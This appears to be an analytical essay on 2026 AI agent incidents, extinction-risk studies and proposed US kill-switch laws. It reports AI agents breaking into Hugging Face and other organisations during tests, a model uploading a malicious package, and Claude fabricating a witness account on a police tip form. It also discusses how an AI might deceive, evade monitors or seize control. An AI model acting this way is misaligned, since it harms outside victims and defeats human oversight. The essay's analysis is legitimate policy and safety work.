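The hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it applied directly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. On 11 July, one agent's discovery, repeated by another, was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

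Both sides can accept that no person ordered or wanted the attack, that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards and missed warnings, and that the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to hurt anyone. OpenAI accepts each side's main point, acknowledging that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The attack seems to have needed both careless people and badly behaved agents, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. The same agents would probably have tried something and failed if people had isolated them better and decided to stop on 27 June. Agents that respected the limits of their task would have left Hugging Face alone, even under the same poor supervision.

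It makes more sense to ask which one people can reliably fix. Better supervision is easier to arrange, because companies already know how to isolate a computer and respond to an alarm. But it has to keep up with agents that are getting better at finding weaknesses. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, the human-threat reading explains the July incidents well but would be a poor guide to later years.

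Hiltzik's claim that the systems had remained under human control needs correcting. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face, which made it hard to control what they did there.

### The other break-ins

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, and it added a fourth case in September. CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police* reported that the company blamed a badly configured test, which allowed internet access while the instructions described a simulation. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public collection of Python software. Anthropic said the package ran on 15 systems.

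People bear more of the blame here than in the Hugging Face case, because the instructions were wrong about something important, and a model that believed them had no reason to worry about real victims. But nobody had chosen those organisations as targets, and a human security tester who noticed that a stranger's computer was responding would be expected to stop and ask. The case against the models therefore depends largely on how clear the signs were that the targets were real. Nobody disputes that a simulated exercise affected real systems without anyone ordering it to.

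The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of the runs. Someone who holds the human-threat view can argue from the other 112 runs that supervisors would have had few problems to deal with. Someone who holds the machine-action view can reply that nobody authorised the 19 actions, and that 8% would be a great many runs at the scale on which OpenAI tests its agents. Both need to be careful with the figure, because the rate may be different in other tests.

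OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian Medicare portal, a government website containing health information. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) lists the hack among the incidents in a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general. The attorney general claims that OpenAI's agents had carried out several dozen hacks by 25 September, including attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, all without the company's knowledge.

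These are one side's allegations in a legal dispute, and it is unclear which describe attempts and which describe successful break-ins. If OpenAI really did not know, that gives some support to the view that people are the danger, because the company was not watching closely enough, and some to the view that AI systems are, because nobody there could have ordered what the agents did.

### The false homicide tip

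All the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that have a detailed public explanation happened during hacking tests, but no longer giving AI systems hacking tasks would not prevent all misbehaviour. Anthropic's October report describes a much tamer test in which Claude visited randomly selected websites. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the form for tips with an invented witness account.

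Claude wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," but Anthropic said the page contained no such description. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* added that Anthropic's agents had also sent 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The applications were incomplete, and the department never processed them.

The form was dated 18 July. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic learned of it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. A spam filter had stopped the tip before any investigator saw it. The police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems, but called the delay unacceptable.

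Claude's instructions offer some support for both readings. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, a Greek account of the report, says that Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences. Anthropic had not explicitly ruled out submitting forms.

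On the human-threat view, the causes were a badly written list of rules, an unsuitable way of choosing websites, and the company's delay of more than two months in looking at the results. On the machine-action view, Claude invented evidence about a murder when it had only been told to try out a website. A false tip could also have had destructive consequences, for example if police had questioned an innocent person because of it, so Claude arguably broke one of its rules. It did leave the name and contact fields empty, which fits the rule about personal data.

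Both readings accept that Anthropic sent the model to websites that real people depend on and that the model itself made up the testimony. The case seems to favour the machine-action view more than its small consequences suggest. No one had removed a filter to see how dangerous Haiku 4.5 could be, or given it a task it couldn't complete. It is also one of the models with a perfect score on Anthropic's blackmail test, which evidently did not measure this behaviour.

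But the tip is poor evidence for the theory that goals lead systems to resist control. A system can do harm that nobody ordered without having a plan, and Claude gained nothing obvious from the tip. It behaved more like someone carelessly filling out a form than like a chess robot protecting its chance to play more chess.

Anthropic said it did not want to play down the findings, because the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become more powerful. It has since restricted some internet access during testing and built tools that block such behaviour automatically. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by calling for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorised person stop a model mid-task. A brake would be useful in a long attack, but nobody at Anthropic knew there was a reason to use one until 72 days after Claude had submitted the form.

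### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quoted LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST says the attack broke California's laws on computer access and unfair competition, and that companies can't escape the consequences by claiming an AI did it.

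The complaint relies mostly on what people did. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reported that the complaint accuses OpenAI of turning off safety filters and then failing to supervise the agents carefully. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported that it also claims OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. OpenAI's account partly supports this claim, since its staff had seen agents using the message board in June. But knowing that agents are breaking the rules of a test does not mean knowing that they will attack another company.

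OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reported that LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and to make the company change how it develops AI. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, and its chief executive said in July that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. LASST says the attack harmed it by forcing it to spend time and money educating regulators and the public. A court might reject that claim without deciding whether a company is responsible for what its agents do.

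Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He has asked for a temporary injunction and wants to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. The lawsuit also includes more familiar complaints, such as the collection of data from children.

LASST treats OpenAI as responsible and its agents as dangerous, warning that autonomous agents will keep hacking and stealing data until a court intervenes. If a court ordered OpenAI to keep its agents out of other people's computers, the company's engineers would still have to work out how to comply.

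### The November outages

After a summer and autumn of incidents, people were quick to suspect AI when something broke. On 12 November, a failure at Microsoft cut off email and other workplace services worldwide for about a day. On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500. In CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), one stranded traveller said the week's events made her wonder, "is this a cyberattack?"

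Microsoft and the FAA both said they had found no sign of malicious activity. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarised their preliminary findings. Microsoft blamed a software defect that it had introduced in July and did not detect until traffic rose. More than 80% of one type of server stopped responding as the load moved from failing machines to the remaining ones. The FAA blamed excessive data traffic for overwhelming old telecommunications equipment. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites involved. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

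Not everybody believed this, partly because the failures continued. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) also listed problems at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Weather Service and the National Security Agency. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. A Republican senator replied that if the failures were all a coincidence, it was the greatest in history.

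The official explanation seems more likely. Large computer systems fail often, and after two major outages journalists will report small ones they would normally ignore, such as a weather website that is down for an hour. Microsoft and the FAA also each said they had found no attacker and described a technical fault that could have caused the damage. Investigators may revise the details, and on 14 November the FAA was still trying to identify the defective equipment.

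CNN's case was a real cyberattack, though not an outage. RadarOnline's *NSA's Top-Secret Communications Network Goes Down Amid 'Heightened' Threat Warning* (2026) named CNN, the BBC, Zoom and HSBC among 178 organisations whose website tools contained malicious code. Security researchers attributed the attack to hackers who had designed the code to steal card details and cryptocurrency payments.

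## Whether AI could kill large numbers of people without human help

Killing people would take much more than breaking into a company's servers, and killing everyone would take much more than killing some people. Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether an AI system's own actions could cause deaths, mass death, or human extinction.

The answer to the first question is almost certainly yes. Business Today, summarising an analysis by MIT Technology Review, points out that a cyberattack on a hospital could kill patients even if the AI did not aim to hurt anyone. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital's computers instead of Hugging Face's, and knocked out a service there as they did at OpenAI, patients might have died. The agents would not have needed to be more capable, or to have the intent to harm that some models seemed to show when they left a trapped executive to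 die in Anthropic's simulation.

Forecasters who estimate the risks of mass death and extinction separately give very different odds for each. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. By these estimates, fewer than one in five such catastrophes would kill everyone. The estimates are old, since the forecasters stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

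### RAND's extinction study

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer's team at RAND, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only extinction. Vermeer explained the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed", and then tried to disprove it. They took three dangers commonly considered existential, worked out how an AI might use each to kill everyone, and looked for what would stop it. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because some people would survive it. They also didn't ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed.

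AI might cause a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if safeguards weakened and it gained control of the weapons' computer systems. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reported that the team thought AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because the command systems have strict safeguards.

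Even a war that used every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but that is too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, though such a war could easily be the worst disaster in history.

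**Pathogens.** A disease can spread without anyone aiming it, so the team took this threat more seriously. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To reduce 8.3 billion people to 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of them.

The team thought an attacker could probably design an outbreak with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help it spread around the world. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. An AI would have to find them and kill them some other way, while the power stations and data centres it relied on were failing for lack of staff. The team couldn't rule out extinction in this scenario or determine whether it was likely.

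The laboratory work would also be difficult. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared it to building with Lego without the instructions. He said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse, and that drug design would otherwise be very easy. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in a real laboratory fits his view, although it used models from 2025. Better advice might prevent some errors, but a person or machine would still have to do the laboratory work.

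**Geoengineering** means deliberately changing the climate. The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone even if AI made it worse, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people produce in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

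The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that this scenario was "a true extinction threat" and might disprove their hypothesis. Although it challenged the hypothesis more than the other scenarios did, AI's role in it is the hardest to see, and the team found it unclear how AI would help bring it about. Whoever tried it would need to produce chemicals on an enormous scale and hide the purpose and effects of that production from international monitoring.

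An attacker could also combine methods, so no single one would have to kill everyone. A catastrophe might also cause extinction indirectly, by leaving only a few survivors who would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Still, the team concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of its scenarios unless an actor deliberately sought it, and that even then the actor would have to overcome significant constraints.

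Much of the study's value comes from identifying obstacles that other people can check, such as the number of warheads or likely survivors. They cannot check a percentage based on intuition in the same way. But the team examined only three threats, so it could not show that AI has no other way to cause extinction.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

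1. It would need the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would need the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would need to keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked any of these would fail, according to the team. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

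Smaller disasters require less to cause. The last column of this table gives the team's conclusions, and the other two give what seems to follow from them for deaths and mass death.

| | Some deaths | Mass death | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of causing extinction | No | No | Yes |
| Control of physical systems | One hospital's computers might be enough | Yes, unless it can get people to act for it | Yes |
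| Deception | Not necessarily | Probably, unless the attack is very fast | Yes |
| Survival without people | No | No | Yes |

AI's dependence on human maintenance, which some people find reassuring, is mainly an obstacle to extinction. An AI could still kill large numbers of people by starting a nuclear war, even if it lost its own power supply an hour later.

The need for persuasion also makes it unclear what "without human help" means. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a superintelligent system might trick a person into making and releasing a virus. That person would be helping without wanting or understanding the result. Nate Soares suggested that an AI might use an automated laboratory instead of a person. In a paper on robotics, RAND researchers warned that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled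 adversaries".

In the Los Angeles Times, Hiltzik cites Vermeer's study to support his own view because all three threats require human action. That reading is fair for now, while laboratories and factories need staff. Gulf News also reported that people carry out the attack in the study's pathogen scenario. But Hiltzik writes that the team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, which makes them sound more confident than Vermeer does. On whether AI will one day kill everyone, Vermeer says it is "not absurd to say it could".

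The most disputed requirement is that the AI have the objective of causing extinction. This seems to mean that someone must give it that objective, but an AI might also adopt it as a means to another goal. In a well-known thought experiment, Nick Bostrom imagined an advanced AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and it eventually turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Nobody told it to kill people, but they are in the way. If the AI deliberately killed them, it would meet the team's first requirement even though no human had intended the result.

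The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, raises a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI that had taken control of humanity would have no need to hurry. Past genocides show that killers who control a population need little technology, and an AI in permanent control could take as long as it liked to find survivors. This is a good answer to the problem of isolated communities, but it assumes that the AI already has control, and getting control would then be most of the difficulty.

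### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons are a mixed case because people deploy them but their software selects the targets. Armies already use autonomous and semi-autonomous drones. Drones used in Libya, for example, needed no link to an operator. Without such a link, nobody can stop a drone that has mistaken a farmer for a soldier.

In the bombing of the primary school in Iran, by contrast, people fired the missiles after AI had helped choose the targets. *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, gives the death toll as 156, somewhat lower than Hiltzik's figure. It cites a Bloomberg report that blamed outdated intelligence about the site and overreliance on an AI targeting program. Military planners were trying to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours of the war and had little time to check the list. When people approve targets faster than they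 can examine them, their weapons differ little from autonomous ones.

As armies use more autonomous weapons, the danger that one will kill someone its owner wanted to spare becomes more important. A thousand drones with the same faulty software may all make the same mistake, whereas human soldiers make different ones.

Today's autonomous weapons can't cause mass death without a great deal of human help. Each drone carries a limited charge, and people have to build, arm and transport it. An AI would have to gain control of a large arsenal, and probably the means to resupply it, before its choice of targets could threaten a whole population. In a later RAND crisis scenario, an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems, but the scenario assumes this control from the start, so it isn't evidence that an AI could achieve it.

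### Russell's chimpanzees

Stuart Russell doubts that people can list all the ways a superior intelligence might kill them. According to Prothom Alo, he gave AFP two examples that resemble Vermeer's: an AI might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or it might persuade people to start a nuclear war, perhaps by hacking into early warning systems. But he said a more advanced system could act in ways beyond human understanding, and that chimpanzees asked how humans could wipe them out probably couldn't give all the right answers either.

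The comparison is a good reason not to treat the study's three threats as a complete list. Humans endanger chimpanzees partly by cutting down forests for farmland, which no chimpanzee could have predicted from watching humans fight. But the comparison doesn't show that any particular unknown method would work. Russell suggested that an AI might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, but burning all the world's known fossil fuels would use up only a small fraction of it. A superintelligence might think of a method that nobody else has, but it would still need enough energy, materials and time to carry it out.

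The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that at some point they will exceed human intelligence. He says his argument depends on nothing more complicated than this.

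Alexander may well be right that AI will become more intelligent than people, but Pinker's limit would still apply. Even a brilliant drug designer has to test whether the drugs work, and a pathogen designer would too. Experiments take time and equipment, which gives people a chance to notice. The limit would be weaker if the AI could learn most of what it needed from existing data or accurate simulations.

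For the next year or two, Russell worries more about human misuse, such as an AI-assisted terror attack. A terrorist already has hands, a harmful objective and other people to maintain the machines, which are among the study's requirements. An AI acting alone would have to obtain all of these. One contributor to the MIT Technology Review analysis saw no realistic way for AI with present-day capabilities to kill everyone. Another was more cautious, because some developments once dismissed as speculation have become more plausible.

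### Multiplying the steps

A common argument against the claim that AI will cause human extinction is that too many things would have to go wrong. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the assumptions behind claims about existential risk from AI. They describe these claims as centred on a power-seeking intelligence that seizes control of critical infrastructure or even of humanity. A skeptic can divide such a story into steps and estimate the chance of each.

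Suppose extinction requires five things to happen:

1. Someone builds an AI with abilities far beyond those of people.
2. It pursues a goal that gives it a reason to kill everyone.
3. It gains control of the physical means to do so.
4. People fail to stop it in time.
5. It reaches the last survivors and keeps running without human maintenance.

If each of the five steps has a 30% chance of happening and none affects the others, the chance of all five happening is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24% (roughly one in 400). This argument is forceful because the result is so low even though 30% per step sounds like an estimate that favors people who predict disaster.

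The weak point is the assumption that no step affects the others. The correct calculation uses the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened:

**P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …**

An AI clever enough to take control of weapons or factories would probably also be good at deceiving people, so the third step makes the fourth more likely. If the first step has a 30% chance, and each of the four later steps has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 7%, which is about 30 times the first answer.

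These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them. The table adds two more cases to show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of all five steps |
|---|---|
| Each step has a 30% chance, whatever happens with the others | 0.24% |
| The first has a 30% chance, and each later step 70% once the previous ones have happened | 7.2% |
| The same, but with three independent ways to complete the last step, each with a 70% chance | 10.0% |
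| The first has a 30% chance, and each later step only 10%, because the earlier steps alert people | 0.003% |

The third row shows why it matters that an AI might have more than one route, since if one way of reaching the survivors fails, another may work. But extra routes help only with the steps they replace, so no number of ways to complete the last step could raise the result above 10.3%, the chance of completing the first four. Three routes that shared no steps, each with a 7.2% chance, would give a combined chance of about 20%, but real routes would nearly all begin with the same powerful AI.

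In the last row, the dependence between steps supports the sceptic's case. A clumsy attempt to seize a power station might frighten governments into shutting down data centres, which would make every later step harder. People who point out that the steps depend on one another often discuss only the ways this makes disaster more likely.

Even if everyone agreed that each of the five steps had a 30% chance by itself, the chance of all five could be anything from zero, if two of them could never both happen, to 30%, if they always happened together. The estimate also depends on how the steps are chosen. A sceptic can lower it by splitting one step into three and forgetting that the parts usually go together, and someone who fears extinction can raise it by leaving out a difficult step.

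Multiplying the probabilities is therefore a poor way to show that extinction is extremely unlikely. It is more useful for finding out where people disagree. For example, two people who both accept the 30% for the first step can ask why only one of them thinks people would probably stop the AI.

### Whether anyone can test the claim

Sceptics have a strong reply to Russell's chimpanzee analogy. Even if every known route is blocked, someone can always say that a superior intelligence would find another, so no evidence could count against the claim. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Coxon has made this objection easier to make by admitting that he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

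Vermeer made a similar objection when he called extinction forecasts "prophecies". This doesn't contradict his study, in which he found that extinction was possible under certain conditions but didn't estimate how likely those conditions were. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is an estimate of likelihood, so it needs a kind of evidence that the study didn't need.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction do not come from any validated model or method. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Past accidents that killed many people are little help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The paper does not object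 to forecasting in general, but it says a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability should be able to explain where that probability came from.

They also recognise that if we wait for better evidence, it may come too late. Nobody could confirm a prediction of extinction and then act on it. A claim may also be true even if nobody can test it, so the lack of a test is a reason to distrust precise estimates of the danger, including very low ones, but doesn't show that the danger is small.

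Parts of the claim can be tested, however. Researchers can measure how well models deceive people or copy themselves, and engineers can find out whether robots can maintain a data centre. If robots still couldn't do that in ten years, an AI would lack one of the four capabilities that Vermeer's team thinks it would need. Success would remove one of the main obstacles to extinction. These tests would reveal little about Russell's unforeseen routes, but they would give people a reason to change their minds about the known ones.

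Forecasters can also make predictions about smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of different sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. The AI systems put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

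A good record of predicting small losses would make these forecasters more believable, but mainly about disasters that happen in similar ways. A system could predict the cost of cyberattacks very well and still provide no useful information about an AI that was waiting to act until it could win.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks predictions of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". She compares the superforecasters' low figures with the 30.5% chance that nine other forecasters gave of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. The extra century may explain some of the gap, but the nine were also predicting a much worse disaster than the death of a tenth of humanity, which should have made their figure lower. Véliz suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth, though she doesn't think we can learn much about the world from either set of numbers.

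Vermeer's recommendations don't depend on any particular estimate of the probability of catastrophe. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He instead recommends that governments reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. These measures would make the three threats harder for an AI to use and would also protect people from one another. He also supports research on AI safety, because it can prevent less serious but more certain harms.

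## What shutdown laws would require and which cases they would cover

Vermeer's measures would help whether the danger came from people or from AI systems. Most proposed AI laws are narrower, because their sponsors have a particular danger in mind.

People who mainly fear misuse want to control who can use powerful models and to make companies answer for the harm. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would control access. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Such a review would probably not have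 prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Such liability can serve the view that people are the danger or the view that AI systems are, since a court could hold a company responsible for what a customer did with its model or for what its own AI agents did.

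People who fear the systems' own actions ask for testing, supervision and the power to shut systems down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would provide for outside assessments of AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Others want to halt development of the most powerful systems altogether.

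Which of the two views someone holds doesn't fully determine which proposals they support. Someone who thinks careless companies are the real danger has good reason to want compulsory supervision, and someone who blames the race between companies may want a halt.

### The text of the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, brought the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) before the House of Representatives. "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions," Lieu said in his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). His examples were financial transactions, control of transport systems, and cyber attack and defence.

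The print of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the drafters probably wrote most of the bill without that attack in mind. This may explain why the bill fits the attack so badly. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), however, described the bill as a direct response to recent incidents such as the attack.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies a cost test to the technology and a revenue test to the company. An AI system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. If renting one chip cost $2 an hour, the threshold would be 50 million chip-hours, and if the price halved, it would double to 100 million. A company counts as a "covered entity" if it operates such technology, offers it to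 others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Such an incident occurs when a covered system, outside testing, does any of the following:

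- It sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

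Only the item about deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. If an agent hid one small mistake from a monitor, that could be a covered incident, although it would not count as a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report.

Once the homeland security secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, the secretary could order the company to do anything from suspending one account to shutting the model down. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records so that investigators could study them. The department would then check that the company had obeyed and report to Congress.

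A company that broke the bill's requirements could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum qualifying revenue of $500 million would owe that entire amount after 25 days. The bill's text contains no provision making developers legally responsible for harms their software causes, although FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that it does.

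Lieu's office describes the emergency power as a response to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower in one respect, because the secretary can give an order only after an incident. Lieu's office also says that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking capabilities, and that the bill addresses this problem. But a dangerous capability is not a covered incident unless the model hides it or uses it in one of the ways the bill lists.

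The bill also covers some misuse, perhaps by accident. If a terrorist used a model to kill 10 people, the model would have done something its developer did not intend, even if it obeyed the terrorist perfectly. The GTG-1002 spying campaign is harder to classify because Anthropic never intended Claude to pursue those organisations' secrets but the hackers did, and the bill has no definition of "operator" that would settle whether the hackers' intentions count.

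### Whether it would have covered the July attack

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identified two obstacles to using the bill against an attack like the July one on Hugging Face. It reported that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

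The wording only partly supports the point about release. The definition of a covered company requires it to offer technology to others, but the definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost. OpenAI presumably qualifies as a covered company because of the models it sells, so it would have to be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an expensive model that only its own staff use. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the company definition repeatedly refers to "such technology", so Congress meant to regulate only the products that bring in the revenue. This argument would not help with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and was distinguished by OpenAI from its "pre-release" model.

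The exception for testing is a more serious obstacle. It covers red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, and "other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI could hardly claim that the environment was controlled once the agents had reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and ExploitGym was plainly a structured test.

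The outcome would depend on what "outside" testing means. If "testing" refers to the activity, the exception covers everything the agents did during their test runs, including the attack on another company. If it refers to the test environment, the exception ended when the agents left that environment. The second reading fits the bill's purpose much better, because bad behaviour is tolerated in a test on the grounds that it can't hurt anyone outside. But a company facing a penalty of $2 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue for the first.

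Some exception for testing is necessary. Without one, Anthropic might have had to report each simulated blackmail to the government, and companies would have a reason to run fewer such tests. Congress could close most of the gap without discouraging testing by limiting the exception to tests that stay inside a controlled environment. Anthropic's break-ins and the false homicide tip raise the same problem because they also happened during tests that reached real computers.

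If the exception did not apply, the attack would probably count as a covered incident, because OpenAI accepts that the agents' actions were misaligned with their tasks.

Even so, the bill would probably have done little to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The 15 days arguably began on 27 June, when staff learned that supposedly isolated agents were using a message board, though that was much weaker evidence of a covered incident than a break-in. The report would then have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack.

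The bill mainly strengthens the last two of the four steps in switching a system off, by requiring companies to be able to stop their models and by letting somebody else decide to stop them. It doesn't require companies to monitor agents or keep them isolated. The 15-day deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can't miss it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false homicide tip and told the police within nine days of discovering it, which would have met a 15-day deadline.

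### The other US bills

Three other proposals would address different parts of the problem. Giella reported on 19 November that there had been little progress toward putting new standards into federal law.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who would stop a system | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies must be able to shut down their models and must report incidents | The company, by its own decision or on a government order | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
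| AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced models sold in the United States must have a kill switch | The company | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | A federal agency must write standards for finding and controlling agents | The organisation whose network the agent is using | Introduced in the House, not enacted |
| Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act | No one may develop or deploy superintelligence | Nobody, if the ban worked | Unveiled on 23 September, not enacted |

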